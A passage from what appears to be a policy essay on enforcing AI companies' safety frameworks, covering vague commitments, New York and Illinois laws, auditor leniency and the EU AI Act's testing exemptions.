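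Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from making precise ones. A prosecutor can easily show that a company broke a promise to pause when a model passes 12 of 15 tests, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" pausing when risks are "severe". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly about whether OpenAI's wording was ambiguous. California could counter this by setting rules for how detailed a framework has to be, one of the choices that Singer and colleagues say the state still faces.

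*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much these audits help will depend on what the auditors examine. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of safety cases tended to check the process instead of the substance. He cited a former railway inspector's complaint that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor who checks only that an AI company followed its framework could approve every step of a lenient rule-out. If companies can choose their auditors, they may look for lenient ones, as applicants can with commercial ethics boards.

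The European Commission has stronger powers because it can examine the model itself as well as the company's paperwork. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice, under which they send their frameworks and reports on each model to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for independent testing of the riskiest models. A developer can skip that testing if it cannot find qualified testers after a proper search, or if the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the two models are similarly safe.
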